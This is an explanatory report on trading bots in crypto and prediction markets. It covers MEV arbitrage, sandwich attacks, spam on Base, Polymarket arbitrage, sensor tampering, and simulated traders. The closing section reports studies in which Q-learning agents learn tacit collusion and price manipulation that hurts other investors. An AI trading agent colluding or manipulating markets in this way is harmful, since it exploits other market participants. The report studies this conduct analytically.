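Four of the 23 major searchers might be taking much more risk. Their trades showed no clear peak within ten seconds, so Wu and colleagues think they probably held their tokens for longer. They mostly traded small tokens, whose prices are more volatile. These four made only 2.7% of the trades that Wu and colleagues first identified, and the profit estimates exclude them. They are the best candidates for searchers who had moved to directional bets, but there is very little information about them.

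#### Perhaps they were different firms all along

Wu and colleagues didn't test whether any operators moved from atomic to CEX-DEX arbitrage. The two trades suit different businesses. A small operator can do atomic arbitrage with little capital, because a failed trade is automatically reversed. CEX-DEX arbitrage requires capital on both exchanges, very fast connections and low trading fees. An established trading firm already has most of these, so it could have started CEX-DEX arbitrage without having done atomic arbitrage.

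The new trade was also profitable enough that a firm might want to enter it even if atomic arbitrage were still lucrative. According to Wu and colleagues, the $233.8 million is comparable to everything atomic arbitrage had earned on Ethereum since September 2022, when the network switched to its current system of validators.

Researchers could test this idea by tracing the owners of the contracts in Sarenche and Liu's crowded group and checking whether those whose margins fell the most were most likely to start trading against Binance. Without that test, there is a lot of evidence of concentration and exit, but only weak evidence that thin margins led anyone to take more risk.

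Rewriting a bot for a new strategy may take much less time in future. *EVAGE* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that writes MEV bots by itself and adapts them to other exchanges and blockchains, though its tests used past blocks.

### Sandwiches

The other suspected change is from arbitrage to preying on users. Suppose the same user is about to spend $10,000 in the pool that holds 1,000 tokens and $100,000, and a bot sees the order before it goes through.

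1. The bot spends $5,000 in the pool and gets 47.6 tokens, which pushes up the price.
2. The user's order goes through at the higher price. The $10,000 buys 82.8 tokens instead of 90.9.
3. The bot sells its 47.6 tokens for $5,971.

The bot has made $971, about twice the $476 from the arbitrage, and the user has 8.1 fewer tokens. Traders call this a sandwich. The user can set a limit, such as accepting no fewer than 90 tokens. The order then fails after step 1, and the bot has to sell its tokens back without a profit.

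*SoK* (2026), a survey of MEV, describes a sandwich as a front-run (trading just before someone) combined with a back-run (trading just after them). The atomic arbitrage above was also a back-run, so a bot that can already do it only has to add a front-run to start taking money from users. Its owner might be tempted to do this even when arbitrage pays well.

Bots were already exploiting ordinary users' orders before arbitrage profits dried up. In 2019, when arbitrage margins were still high, *Flash Boys 2.0* described bots that jumped ahead of these orders. Sarenche and Liu list sandwich attacks alongside arbitrage between DEXs as one of the prominent early kinds of MEV.

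Seeing pending orders seems to matter much more. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) looked for sandwich attacks on several cheaper networks built on Ethereum, where pending orders are private. It found many sandwich-like trades, but their typical profit was about zero and most were probably accidental. If thin profits were enough to push traders into sandwich attacks, there should have been more real ones.

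On Ethereum itself, many users now send their orders through private channels, but a few bots have found ways to attack these orders too. *No Place to Hide* (2026) counted 30,607 such attacks by seven bots, two of which made 78% of them. Between 33% and 77% of each bot's sandwiches spanned more than one block. A bot that has to wait for a later block to sell is exposed to price changes in the meantime. Between 9% and 26% of each bot's attacks failed.

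These sandwiches carry more risk than ones inside a single block, but the obvious cause is that users hid their orders, which made the older, safer version harder to carry out. The bots also didn't compete side by side for long, as one usually took over from another within a week. The two that were active into 2026 gave up 37% and 30% of their gross profit, compared with 86% and 53% for those active in 2024. Profit per dollar of revenue was therefore rising, which the study attributes mainly to lower Ethereum fees.

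### The brothers who robbed the sandwich bots

In April 2023 two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, took about $25 million from sandwich bots in 12 seconds. They ran an Ethereum validator and exploited a bug in the relay software.

A validator normally has to sign a block before seeing its contents, because otherwise it could copy or rearrange the searchers' trades. The brothers sent out orders as bait, and the bots prepared to sandwich those orders. When the brothers' validator got its turn, it signed a block header (a short summary of the block) that contained false information. The relay should have kept the block's contents hidden, but it released them. The brothers then replaced the block with their own version, in which the bots still made their first purchases but the brothers sold tokens instead of buying them.

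In the example pool, suppose the bot spends $5,000 and the bait buyer then sells 1,000 tokens. The bot's 47.6 tokens are now worth about $1,220. The bots' owners had treated the sandwich as nearly riskless, which it was as long as the relay worked and the validator followed the usual procedure.

American prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud and related crimes in May 2024. A jury couldn't agree on a verdict in 2025. Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them on 16 November 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, so they won't face a second trial.

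Wire fraud requires a false statement that matters, and Clarke found that prosecutors hadn't proved one. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) explains that the false information in the header had no effect on what the relay did. According to *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026), Clarke also called Ethereum a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". She said she wasn't deciding whether the brothers had behaved morally or had broken some other law.

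The acquittal lowers the rule risk for anyone who wants to try something similar, though not to zero. Another judge doesn't have to follow the ruling, prosecutors could choose different charges, and the brothers spent two and a half years under indictment.

These accounts give no evidence that the brothers had run out of honest profits. The $25 million is enough to explain what they did, since it was almost three times the total net profit that all 855 contracts in Sarenche and Liu's data made from atomic arbitrage in 2023.

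## Base: bots that replaced searching with mass guessing

On Ethereum, a bot that loses the bidding for a trade usually pays nothing. On Base, a faster and cheaper blockchain built on Ethereum, failed attempts still go into blocks, and each one costs a small fee. Between June 2025 and February 2026, arbitrage bots on Base succeeded 21.4 million times and failed 985.6 million times, or about 42 failures a second.

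Wu and Öz, who counted the bots, compare them to two customers who want the same rare book. One waits for the shop's website to update, which happens every ten minutes, and then makes an offer. The other keeps checking the shop's live inventory, slowing the system down, and buys the book the moment it arrives.

In what Wu and Öz call targeted search, a bot uses its own computer to find a price gap, then sends a transaction to exploit it. In probabilistic search, a bot sends transactions without knowing whether there is a gap. Each transaction reads the prices in many pools as it runs, trades if it finds a profit, and otherwise stops. Flashbots' *MEV and the limits of scaling* describes one such transaction that used about 2.6 million units of gas to read prices and then stopped without trading.

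### Telling a search from a guess

Every transaction leaves a trace, a record of each program it called while it ran. Wu and Öz sampled up to 50 successful arbitrages per bot per week and, for each one, compared the pools the bot read before its first trade with the pools it traded in.

- **It read no pools.** The bot had found the trade beforehand.
- **It read only the pools it traded in.** The bot was probably checking a route it had already chosen, though it might have been searching a very short list.
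- **It read other pools too.** The bot was searching on-chain.

A bot that reads pools A, B, C and D but trades only in A and C must have been choosing its route as it ran, since it had no other use for B and D. One such transaction, checked by hand, was enough to label the bot an on-chain searcher for the week.

A failed transaction often has no route to examine, so Wu and Öz gave a bot's failures the same label as its successes. This assumes that the bot used the same method whether it failed or succeeded, which is reasonable because the two methods need quite different programs.

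The fees below include the cost of failures, converted at $2,500 per ether.

| What the bot did | Successes | Failures | Failures per success | Fees per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the trade beforehand | 7.67m | 23.6m | 3 | 24 cents |
| Checked only its own route | 8.83m | 27.6m | 3 | 11 cents |
| Searched on-chain | 4.87m | 934.3m | 192 | 63 cents |

On-chain searchers made 22.8% of the successful trades and about 95% of the failures. Their failures used 19.59% of all the gas on Base, while successful arbitrages of every kind used 1.31%.

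### Who bears the risk of 192 failures?

A bot that fails 192 times for every success isn't much of a gamble for its owner. Atomic arbitrage carries no market risk, and the owner takes execution risk only in tiny amounts that mostly average out. A bot that sends 100,000 attempts at these odds can expect about 518 successes, and if the attempts are independent, the total will typically vary by only about 23 either way. The owner's bigger worry is that rivals will lower the success rate while the fees keep adding up.

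Other people bear much of the burden. Before July 2025, on-chain searchers' failures used between a third and a half of Base's gas each week. This raises fees for everyone when blocks are full, and the computers that run the network must process every failure even when there is room to spare. *Blockspace Under Pressure* (Wang, Saraf and colleagues, 2026) reports that several services for looking up transactions, including Etherscan, announced that they would stop giving software free access to Base data because handling so many transactions cost too much. It also cites a finding that in early 2025, bots of this kind used more than half the gas on Base and a similar network, Optimism, but paid less than a quarter of the fees.

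### Cheap guesses rather than thin profits

Lower fees explain the timing of the guessing better than shrinking arbitrage profits do. In March 2024 an Ethereum upgrade made networks like Base much cheaper to run, and Base then expanded its capacity. Wang and colleagues found that by June 2025 spam on Base used 184 times as much gas as it had at the upgrade, while everything else used 11.4 times as much. Gogol, Schneider and Tessone (2025) found in *First-Spammed, First-Served* that failed arbitrage also intensified on several such networks after the upgrade. Base acknowledged that it had more capacity than ordinary users needed and that this was attracting spam.

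Wang and colleagues also have a simple model of how many guesses a block will attract. Suppose a price gap worth r opens at a random point in a block that contains S guesses. The next guess after that point wins. There are S + 1 places where the gap could open, and in one of them, after the last guess, nobody wins. Each guess therefore earns r/(S + 1) on average. If an attempt costs c, bots keep adding guesses until

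S = r/c − 1

In this model, a gap worth $1 attracts 99 guesses if each costs 1 cent, and 49 if each costs 2 cents. A gap worth 50 cents also attracts 49 guesses at 1 cent each, so smaller opportunities lead to less guessing. Bots guess so much because attempts are cheap, and all that guessing makes the profit per attempt thin.

### Ten auctions instead of one

Base has changed its rules several times. Each change works as a rough natural experiment because it altered the bots' circumstances from outside, so researchers can compare what happened before and after.

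Until July 2025, Base ordered the transactions in each two-second block mainly by fee. On 7 July it began dividing each block into ten slices of 200 milliseconds and ordering each slice separately. (Base replaced these slices with full blocks every 200 milliseconds on 5 November 2026, according to its *Configuration Changelog*.) The early slices had less room, so a transaction that read dozens of pools could miss a slice that a smaller one fitted into. Targeted bots also got fresher prices, and their success rate rose from 35.8% to 43.6%.

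On-chain searchers fell from 63.1% of active bots in the four weeks before the change to 25.1% in the four weeks after it, mostly because bots left. But their total failures rose only slightly, from 68.4 million to 70.5 million, so failures per on-chain searcher active in a given week rose from about 72,490 to 314,710.

Wu and Öz think the remaining bots guessed more often because each guess had become less likely to work. This is the Base evidence that looks most like agents taking more risk under pressure. The on-chain searchers' success rate fell from 5.7% to 3.8%, and they paid about a fifth more in gas per success.

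But the average could also have risen because the bots that guessed least left, or because newcomers rather than survivors did the heavier guessing.

A few operators also had a large effect on the total. In the week beginning 10 August, failed attempts used about half as much gas as they had over the previous four weeks, largely because four bots stopped or cut back. Protos' *Your L2 transaction fees are higher because of MEV spam, report* had earlier attributed more than 80% of the spam on Base to two searchers.

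#### What else changed that summer?

On-chain searchers were already leaving before the new slices arrived. Their number fell from 309 a week in mid-June to 125 in early July, probably because a craze for tokens linked to AI agents was fading. Base had lowered its target for gas use by more than a quarter on 18 June, in the middle of the "before" period. Wu and Öz therefore also compared just the two weeks before the slices arrived with the two weeks after, a window that begins after that cut. The share of on-chain searchers still fell from 60.7% to 28.4%, which is convincing evidence that the slices caused much of the exit.

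*Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition* (Anchuri, Felten and Mamageishvili, 2026) compared 3,032 addresses that bid high and failed often with a comparison group of 8,053 that were about as active but did neither. After the change, the priority fee that the high-bidding addresses paid fell by 59% of its earlier level, relative to the comparison group. Bots no longer had to outbid everyone in a two-second block to go first.

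So the slices made winning cheaper for some bots while making on-chain search less productive. This makes them a good test of how bots respond to an auction's rules, but a poor one of how they respond to thinner profits. Failure rates also rose, but Anchuri and colleagues don't attribute the rise to the slices, because they had chosen the competitive addresses partly for failing often.

### Two new tokens bring back the guessers

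In September 2025, two newly launched tokens, AVNT and MIRROR, brought on-chain searchers back. Over four weeks, Wu and Öz counted 504 of these bots, 464 of which appeared only in that period. Most lasted a week or less. Together the 504 bots failed 147 million times, and the short-lived ones accounted for 72% of those failures.

A new token trades in pools that targeted bots haven't yet added to their lists, so a bot that searches as it runs has a temporary advantage. AVNT kept producing arbitrage after September, but only 13 of the 504 were still trading it. Bots that found their trades beforehand took the largest share.

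In this case the bots were chasing new profits rather than replacing old ones. Wu and Öz treat the episode as an illustration because on 17 September Base also began limiting the gas a single transaction could use, which could have affected the heaviest searchers.

### Putting a price on each guess

Base then made guessing more expensive. It introduced a minimum fee per unit of gas in December 2025 and raised it four times by February 2026. With ether at $2,500, a typical failed on-chain search cost at least 0.014 cents under the first minimum and at least 0.35 cents under the last. At 192 failures per success, the minimum cost of those failures rose from about 3 cents to about 66 cents, so an arbitrage worth 20 cents would no longer cover it.

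Wang and colleagues compared gas use over equal periods before and after each step.

| Date of change | Minimum fee (gwei) | Gas used by spam | All other gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 December 2025 | 0.0002 | −40% | +9% |
| 18 December 2025 | 0.0005 | −55% | +19% |
| 22 January 2026 | 0.001 | +104% | −6% |
| 2 February 2026 | 0.002 | +48% | −6% |
| 19 February 2026 | 0.005 | −20% | −3% |

The two increases in spam overlap with a burst of new meme tokens in late January and early February. The large drop after 18 December also has other possible causes. Arbitrage slumped in late December, and The Cryptonomist (2025) reported that Base was raising its gas limit and gas target in the same update. The first and last steps are the easiest to interpret, and spam fell after both. It then stayed mostly below 10% of Base's gas from March to June 2026.

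Wu and Öz found that on-chain searchers fell from 22.0% to 8.4% of active bots over the five steps. But the number of searchers fell only from 42 to 35, so most of the drop in share came from growth in other kinds of bot.

Many more bots came and went than those totals show. Around the first step, 27 of the 42 bots left and 22 arrived. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, but the 15 that stayed became more productive, with their trading volume per attempt rising from $0.36 to $0.87. Around the last step, it rose from $0.46 to $1.31 among the bots that stayed. Bots that guessed constantly could survive if their successful trades were large enough, but those making small trades tended to disappear. Unlike the slices, the fees didn't make the remaining bots read fewer pools per attempt.

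Higher costs therefore seem to have driven out low-value guessing rather than pushed bots into something more dangerous. But a bot would look the same in these figures whether its owner gave up or moved on to sandwich attacks or another blockchain.

### Bidding instead of guessing

In an online discussion of the study, a reader suggested raising the minimum fee another tenfold. Wu and Öz agreed that this would end on-chain search and about 95% of the failures. But they warned that more bots might then switch to targeted search and compete for the same trades, with all but one failing each time. They also want auctions for these opportunities.

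Polygon, another cheap blockchain, already had a private auction called FastLane. A bot could bid for the place right behind a trade that opened a price gap, or it could spam, sending many copies of a transaction in the hope that one landed in that place. *Unpacking Maximum Extractable Value on Polygon* (Vostrikov, Madhwal and colleagues, 2025) covers both methods from January 2023 to October 2024. Bots earned about $12 million from arbitrage in that period, 13% of it through FastLane. Over time the auction's share grew and more searchers joined it, while fewer used spam.

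Vostrikov and colleagues counted every successful arbitrage outside FastLane as spam and didn't count failures, so their figures aren't comparable with those from Base. FastLane trades earned more on average, but that may be because bidders picked the larger opportunities. The totals don't show how many of the new bidders used to be spammers. Validators received over 75% of the money in bids and fees, whichever method the searchers used.

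## Prediction markets and live contests: AI agents trading real money

Bots also look for easy profits in prediction markets, where people trade shares in future events. A "yes" share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and a "no" share does the opposite. A yes share priced at 65 cents implies about a 65% chance that the event will happen.

Suppose a yes share costs 48 cents and a no share costs 49 cents. A bot that buys one of each pays 97 cents and receives $1 whatever happens, so it is guaranteed a profit of 3 cents before fees.

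Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, looked for trades like this on Polymarket, a large prediction market on the Polygon blockchain. They analysed 86 million bets on events decided between April 2024 and April 2025, and estimated that traders had made $39.6 million from arbitrage. The top three accounts' profits add up to $4.4 million in the study's table, though DL News' *Polymarket users lost millions of dollars to ‘bot-like’ bettors* gives $4.2 million. The most successful account made about $2 million from 4,049 transactions, an average of nearly $500 each.

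### Was it really arbitrage?

The 3 cents is hard for a bot to get. Polymarket treats an offer to sell no at 49 cents as an offer to buy yes at 51 cents, because the two are financially equivalent. In the example, one person will pay 51 cents for yes and another will sell it for 48. The exchange can match them directly, which leaves nothing for a bot. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) checked more than 300 million messages from one week in May 2026 and found that the yes and no offers mirrored each other exactly, apart from 20 isolated data errors.

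Yet Saguillo and colleagues attributed about $10.6 million to trading both sides of a single question. They counted two purchases as one arbitrage if the same account made them within 950 blocks, which they took to be about an hour. A trader could buy yes at 48 cents, wait half an hour until yes rose to 51, and then buy no at 49. The trader would then have a guaranteed profit of 3 cents, but would have spent that half hour betting that yes would rise. If yes had fallen instead, the trader might never have bought no, and the loss wouldn't appear in the total.

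Most of the remaining money came from events with several possible outcomes. Suppose three candidates are running for office, and "No" shares, which pay $1 if a candidate loses, cost 60, 65 and 70 cents. Two of the three must lose, so a trader who buys all three shares for $1.95 will receive $2.

The trader might have to wait months for the election, but Polymarket has a converter that pays out the $2 immediately. It can also swap a no share in A and a no share in B for $1 and a yes share in C, since the two combinations are worth the same whoever wins. The converter doesn't work in the other direction, so a trader who buys yes shares in all three candidates for a total of 97 cents has to hold them until the result.

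Gebele and colleagues counted an arbitrage only if the trader used the converter within about ten seconds of buying the shares, or assembled a complete set within ten minutes. They found $291,424 in profit for the same year, less than 1% of the earlier estimate. Their figure is a better guide to how much of the money was safe profit, because when a trader takes an hour to complete an arbitrage, prices can move against them during that hour. But it doesn't simply correct the earlier estimate, since it also leaves out single-question trades.

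### How long the gaps last

For a UCLA thesis, *An Empirical Analysis of Arbitrage and Insider Trading on Polymarket NBA Markets*, Yang (2026) recorded the offers on 173 basketball games in February and March 2026. Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026) report the same results in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*. The last row of the table comes from Gebele and colleagues' sample of hours in April and May 2026.

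| Where the gap appeared | Gaps | Typical duration |
|---|---|---|
| Yes and no on one basketball question | 7 | 3.6 seconds |
| Two related bets on one basketball game | 290 | 16 seconds |
| Events with several possible outcomes | 624 | 16 seconds for 253 of them, but at least 50 minutes for 366 |

The 3.6-second figure mostly reflects how often Yang's software checked the markets. Each full check took 3.6 to 5.5 seconds, so the software missed any gap that opened and closed between checks, and it counted a gap seen only once as lasting until the next check. Some of the seven gaps may not have existed, since Gebele and colleagues found that delays in Polymarket's data can create false gaps of this kind.

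Traders can also profit by combining related bets. One bet might pay $1 if the Cavaliers beat the Magic, and another might pay $1 if the Magic either win or lose by a single point. At least one of them has to pay, so buying both for a total of 99 cents guarantees a profit of at least a cent. If the Cavaliers win by exactly one point, both bets pay and the trader receives $2, but Cheng and colleagues found that this double payout never happened.

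These gaps were real but tiny. About three-quarters of them had too few shares on offer to spend $100, and the average was only about 15 shares. A trader who caught every basketball gap of either kind and spent up to $100 on each would have made about $770 in a month, or less than $5 a game.

The gaps that lasted at least 50 minutes weren't necessarily easy profits, because nearly all the gaps that Gebele and colleagues found were on the yes side, where the converter doesn't work. Buying a set of yes shares for 99 cents six months before the event earns about 2% a year and ties up the money until then, so a gap like that can stay open however many bots are watching it.

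### From a dollar to eight cents

Competition seems to have reduced the profit from the converter. The median profit per conversion was about $1 until July 2024, about 20 cents in late 2024 and 2025, and about 8 cents by early 2026. More traders took part, and more of their conversions lost money. Gebele and colleagues think this is consistent with growing competition, but warn that the mix of markets also changed.

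Traders also weren't sticking to the safest version of the trade. Only 19% of the estimated profit came from converting a complete set of no shares into cash. Most of the rest came from partial conversions, which leave the trader with yes shares to sell and therefore some market risk. (Some of that profit exists only on paper, because Gebele and colleagues had to estimate the value of unsold shares.)

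In most conversions, the trader also bought at least some of the shares by posting an offer and waiting for someone to accept it. This is cheaper than paying the asking price, but it adds execution risk, because a trader who has two of the three "no" shares may find that the third has become too expensive.

None of this shows that thin profits caused the extra risk. Partial conversions might have been the better trade all along, and the published totals don't show whether individual traders switched methods. Comparing the same accounts in early 2024 and early 2026 would be much more informative.

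### What else the bots do

Some bots watch prices on a faster market and trade on Polymarket before its prices adjust. Chepkova (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground*, describes an account that reportedly turned $300 into more than $400,000 in a month. It traded contracts on whether a cryptocurrency's price would rise over 15 minutes, using prices from exchanges such as Binance.

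Suppose a yes share costs 52 cents on Polymarket, and a jump in the price of bitcoin on Binance raises the true chance of yes to 70%. A bot that buys the share makes 18 cents on average. It might sell as soon as Polymarket's price catches up, but if it holds the share to the end, it has a 30% chance of losing the 52 cents. Bots race to trade first, as in high-frequency trading, but the winner gets a favourable bet on the price's direction instead of a guaranteed profit.

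Polymarket only introduced the 15-minute contracts in October 2025, according to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026). A new and very profitable opportunity would have attracted bots anyway, so it isn't clear that they moved to these bets because ordinary arbitrage had dried up.

Other agents try to forecast events. Polystrat, an AI agent from Valory, trades on Polymarket around the clock for its user, according to Valory co-founder David Minarsch. An agent like this takes market risk from the start. If it correctly judges that a 50-cent share has a 55% chance of paying out, it makes 5 cents on average but loses its 50 cents 45% of the time.

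Minarsch's description doesn't include the number of Polystrat users who make money, and the figures for Polymarket as a whole aren't much help. Chepkova reports that 14 of the 20 most profitable accounts were bots, and that by some estimates only 7–8% of all accounts make money consistently. But a list of the top 20 leaves out every bot that lost money, and if a thousand bots bet at random, the luckiest 14 would still look very skilful.

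Bots can also make markets, which means offering to buy and sell the same share at slightly different prices. In *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026), the gap between the two prices is typically about 4% for shares that cost around 50 cents. A bot might buy at 49 cents and sell at 51, making 2 cents. But if news cuts the share's value to 30 cents before the bot sells, it loses 19 cents, more than it makes from nine successful pairs of trades.

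The typical market had the equivalent of about 32 equally active market-makers, so no single firm dominated. Dubach also found accounts trading with themselves, which can make a market look busier than it is. These trades made up about 1% of trading in the typical market but 22% in the worst.

### Looking for insiders

A basketball bettor who knows about an unannounced injury can make money without arbitrage. Yang tried to identify such bettors from their trades, which is difficult because nobody has a list of confirmed insiders to check the results against.

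Yang therefore used profit as a stand-in. An account counted as a suspected insider in a game if its profit was in the top 5%, its return was at least 60%, and at least 90% of its money was on one side. Yang found 462 such cases. But a lucky gambler could easily qualify. Anyone who buys a winning share for 62 cents and holds it earns a return of 61%, so a large bet on one team at that price would usually pass all three tests if the team won.

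Yang then trained a model to find unusual accounts without giving it data on who had won. It flagged 356 of about 35,500 cases, and 33 of those were among the 462 suspects. Random guessing would have found about five, so the model did better than chance. But it missed 93% of the suspects, and most of the accounts it flagged looked like bots that had traded in thousands of markets.

The 33 typically made bets that were enormous by their own standards, all within about nine hours of the game. That is when news about injuries tends to come out, so inside information is a reasonable explanation. They also took 9.2% of all the profits in the study, but this isn't independent evidence, because Yang had defined suspects partly by how much they made. (The thesis's conclusion credits them with 11.7%, which is actually the share of all 356 flagged cases.)

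This suggests that bots are not drifting into insider trading. The suspected insiders mostly looked like ordinary users with newer accounts who had traded in few markets, while the accounts that looked automated tended to buy near-certain outcomes late in trading.

### A warm day at Charles de Gaulle

In April 2026, somebody may have tampered with a temperature sensor to win a bet on Polymarket. The site reportedly settled bets on the temperature in Paris using a single sensor near Charles de Gaulle airport. On 6 April, the sensor's reading jumped by 4°C in twelve minutes, while other sources showed different temperatures. A trader who had bet on an unusually warm day made almost €30,000, according to Euronews (2026).

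The recorded temperature in Paris jumped again later that month. NPR (2026) reported that a trader bet $119 on the city's temperature on 15 April and made $21,398, which implies a price of about half a cent per share. Euronews dates the second jump to 19 April. After local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause, the trader deleted the account.

The two contracts attracted about $1.4 million in bets, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police. A French weather association suspected a betting scam, according to *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim. There was also an unverified rumour that someone had used a hair dryer to tamper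 with the station.

Any physical tampering would have required a person at the airport, even if a program placed the bets. Thin profits are also an unlikely motive, since a return of 180 times the stake is tempting even when arbitrage pays well. A trader who can delete an account and open another also has very little franchise value to lose.

Bots are better suited to manipulating a price in the last few seconds before a bet ends. In February 2026, Polymarket introduced contracts on whether bitcoin would rise over five minutes. If bitcoin is $1 below its starting price with a second to go, buying enough of it to raise the price by $2 can make a yes share pay $1 instead of nothing.

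*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* reports that in a typical five-minute period, traders exchanged about 105,000 shares on Polymarket, each worth at most $1, and $3.15 million of bitcoin on Binance, where a manipulator would probably trade. The manipulator would therefore have to move a market about 30 times larger than the one that pays out. In the Jane Street case, by contrast, the options market was much larger than the market in the underlying shares. But if the Polymarket contract is nearly tied, the manipulator only needs a tiny change in the bitcoin price.

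In August 2026, Polymarket began settling these contracts on an average price, which makes pushing the price at the last second much less useful. If the average covered 60 seconds, for example, pushing the price up by $2 for one second would raise the average by only about 3 cents.

Some other bets depend on human judgement. If traders dispute a result, holders of a token called UMA vote on it. Saguillo and colleagues point out that large holders can influence the outcome.

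### Alpha Arena

In Alpha Arena, a contest that began in late 2025, language models traded leveraged crypto contracts. They could buy a contract to profit if the cryptocurrency rose, or sell one to profit if it fell.

The contest doesn't test whether language models take more risks when profits are thin, because its format required directional trading and so left them no safe arbitrage to lose. If a model used a lot of leverage, the reason might be its instructions, overconfidence, or the incentive to gamble when only first place matters.

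A single season is also weak evidence of skill. Suppose six models trade with 10x leverage, three betting that bitcoin will rise and three that it will fall. If bitcoin rises by 5%, three models gain 50% and three lose half their money. The gap on the leaderboard would look like a large difference in ability, even if the models had chosen their bets at random.

A better test would let the models choose between a safe arbitrage and a leveraged bet on prices. The organisers could gradually reduce the arbitrage profit for half of the models and leave it unchanged for the rest. If only the first half started betting, the falling profit would be the likely cause.

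## Simulated traders that learn to collude and manipulate

In a simulated market, researchers know exactly how much each trader would earn by competing honestly. Nobody knows this for real traders such as Jane Street or the bots on Polymarket. The economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji ran two studies of RL agents in simulated markets. In the first, the agents learned to compete less aggressively than they could have. In the second, they learned to push up a price and sell to investors who follow trends.

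### How a Q-learning agent chooses

The agents use Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. Each agent keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every action. An entry, called a Q-value, estimates how much the agent will earn, now and later, if it takes that action in that situation. After each trade, the agent updates one entry:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (π + δ × best Q in the next situation)

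Here π is the profit from the trade and δ is the discount factor, as in the franchise-value calculation. The forgetting rate α is the weight the agent puts on its latest experience.

Suppose α is 0.1, δ is 0.95 and the entry for a large order is 100. The agent places a large order, makes $20, and reaches a situation where the best entry is 90. That experience is worth 20 + 0.95 × 90 = 105.5, so the entry rises to 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 105.5 = 100.55.

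The agent usually picks the action with the highest entry, but sometimes it picks one at random to find out what happens. It picks at random nearly all the time early in training and hardly ever by the end.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) gave each agent a table of 46,500 entries. The rows covered the last price, the asset's last value and its current value, and the columns covered 15 order sizes. The agents couldn't communicate or see each other's orders.

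### Why two informed traders would rather hold back

The agents in the first study know what an asset is worth before anyone else does. They trade alongside noise traders, whose orders are unrelated to the asset's value, and investors who ignore news and buy more when the price is low. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total orders from the agents and noise traders.

Suppose two agents can buy an asset that is usually worth $100 but is now worth $112. Each unit they buy raises the price by $1, and there are no noise traders yet.

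- **They compete.** Each buys 4 units, the price rises to $108, and each makes $16.
- **They act as a cartel.** Each buys 3 units, the price rises to $106, and each makes $18.
- **One cheats on the cartel.** It buys 4.5 units while the other buys 3. The price rises to $107.50, so the cheat makes $20.25 and the other makes $13.50.

An agent that cheats earns an extra $2.25 once. If the other agent responds by competing, both go back to earning $16 a round, which costs the cheat $2 each round. With δ at 0.95, one round of this costs $1.90 in today's money, so cheating is still profitable, but two rounds cost about $3.70, which is more than the cheat gained. With δ at 0.5, two rounds would cost only $1.50, so an impatient agent would cheat anyway.

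Economists call the response a price-trigger strategy. Each trader holds back as long as the price stays near the level expected from restrained trading, and competes for a while if the price goes well beyond it. Traders don't need to see each other's orders, because they can infer them from the price.

### What the agents learned

Dou and colleagues measured profits on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the cartel level. When there was little noise, two agents averaged about 0.75, which was roughly 10% more profit than under competition. In the example, a score of 0.75 would be $17.50 each.

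An experiment tested whether a price trigger was responsible for the restrained trading by making one trained agent trade more heavily for a single period. That agent earned more and its rival earned less. In the next period, both traded aggressively and did worse than usual, then gradually returned to restrained trading.

The agents also reacted to changes in the noise traders' orders, since these move the price too. An unexpected order equal to 0.25% of an agent's usual order had no effect on average. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all set off aggressive trading of about the same strength, as expected if any change above a threshold triggers the same response.

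The most convincing test removed the most recent price from the agents' tables, so they could no longer react to it. Their profits fell to the competitive level.

#### How a punishment can emerge from a table

No agent worked out that its rival had cheated and deserved a response. Dou and colleagues explain how the pattern can develop from ordinary updates, in roughly these steps:

1. At first, everyone's orders are mostly random. Large orders do best against random rivals, so they get high entries in every situation.
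2. As the random choices fade, all the agents place large orders. The price moves a long way and profits are low, so the entries for what happens after a big price move become low too.
3. An agent that places a large order after a modest price move lands in that low-value situation. The entry for doing so keeps falling until it is below the entry for a small order. The agents then switch to small orders after modest moves, earn more, and raise those entries further.

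After a big price move, a large order still has the highest entry. The agents therefore trade gently until something moves the price too far, and then trade aggressively for a while.

Low competitive profits play a part here because they lower the entries in step 3. In that limited sense, collusion is a response to unprofitable competition. But the agents collude because they have learned, over millions of rounds, that competing with each other earns less than holding back, not because they have lost a safe profit they used to have.

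### When the agents are merely bad at learning

With a lot of noise, the agents can infer little from the last price about what a rival did, so a price trigger can't work. They still earned well above the competitive level. Dou and colleagues call the low-noise result "artificial intelligence" and the high-noise one "artificial stupidity".

The earlier table can show how this stupidity arises. Suppose the entry is 100 for a large order and 95 for a small one. The agent places a large buy order just as noise traders also rush to buy, which pushes the price far too high, and the agent loses $200. If the next situation is again worth 90, the experience counts as −114.5 and the entry for a large order falls to 78.55. The agent now prefers small orders and will hardly ever try a large one again, so the large-order entry stays too low.

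If noise traders had happened to sell instead, the agent might have made $240, and the entry would have risen to 122.55, which is too high. The agent would then keep placing large orders, and ordinary results would bring the entry back down. An entry that is too low after bad luck isn't corrected this way, because the agent stops placing large orders.

Large orders lose the most when the noise goes against them, so the agents end up avoiding placing them. The agents behave as if they disliked risk, although their only reward is profit. In Anand and colleagues' simulation, the RL investors that pulled out of healthy funds learned excessive caution in much the same way.

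It is a stretch to call this collusion. When Dou and colleagues made one agent trade more heavily in the noisy market, it took profit from its rival, and the rival didn't react. The first agent then went back to small orders. Each agent could have earned more by trading more heavily but had failed to learn this. The study counts this as collusion because it defines collusion by high profits and the harm that deviating does to others, rather than by intent.

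Collusion was weakest at intermediate noise levels, which were too high for a reliable trigger but too low to make the agents avoid large orders.

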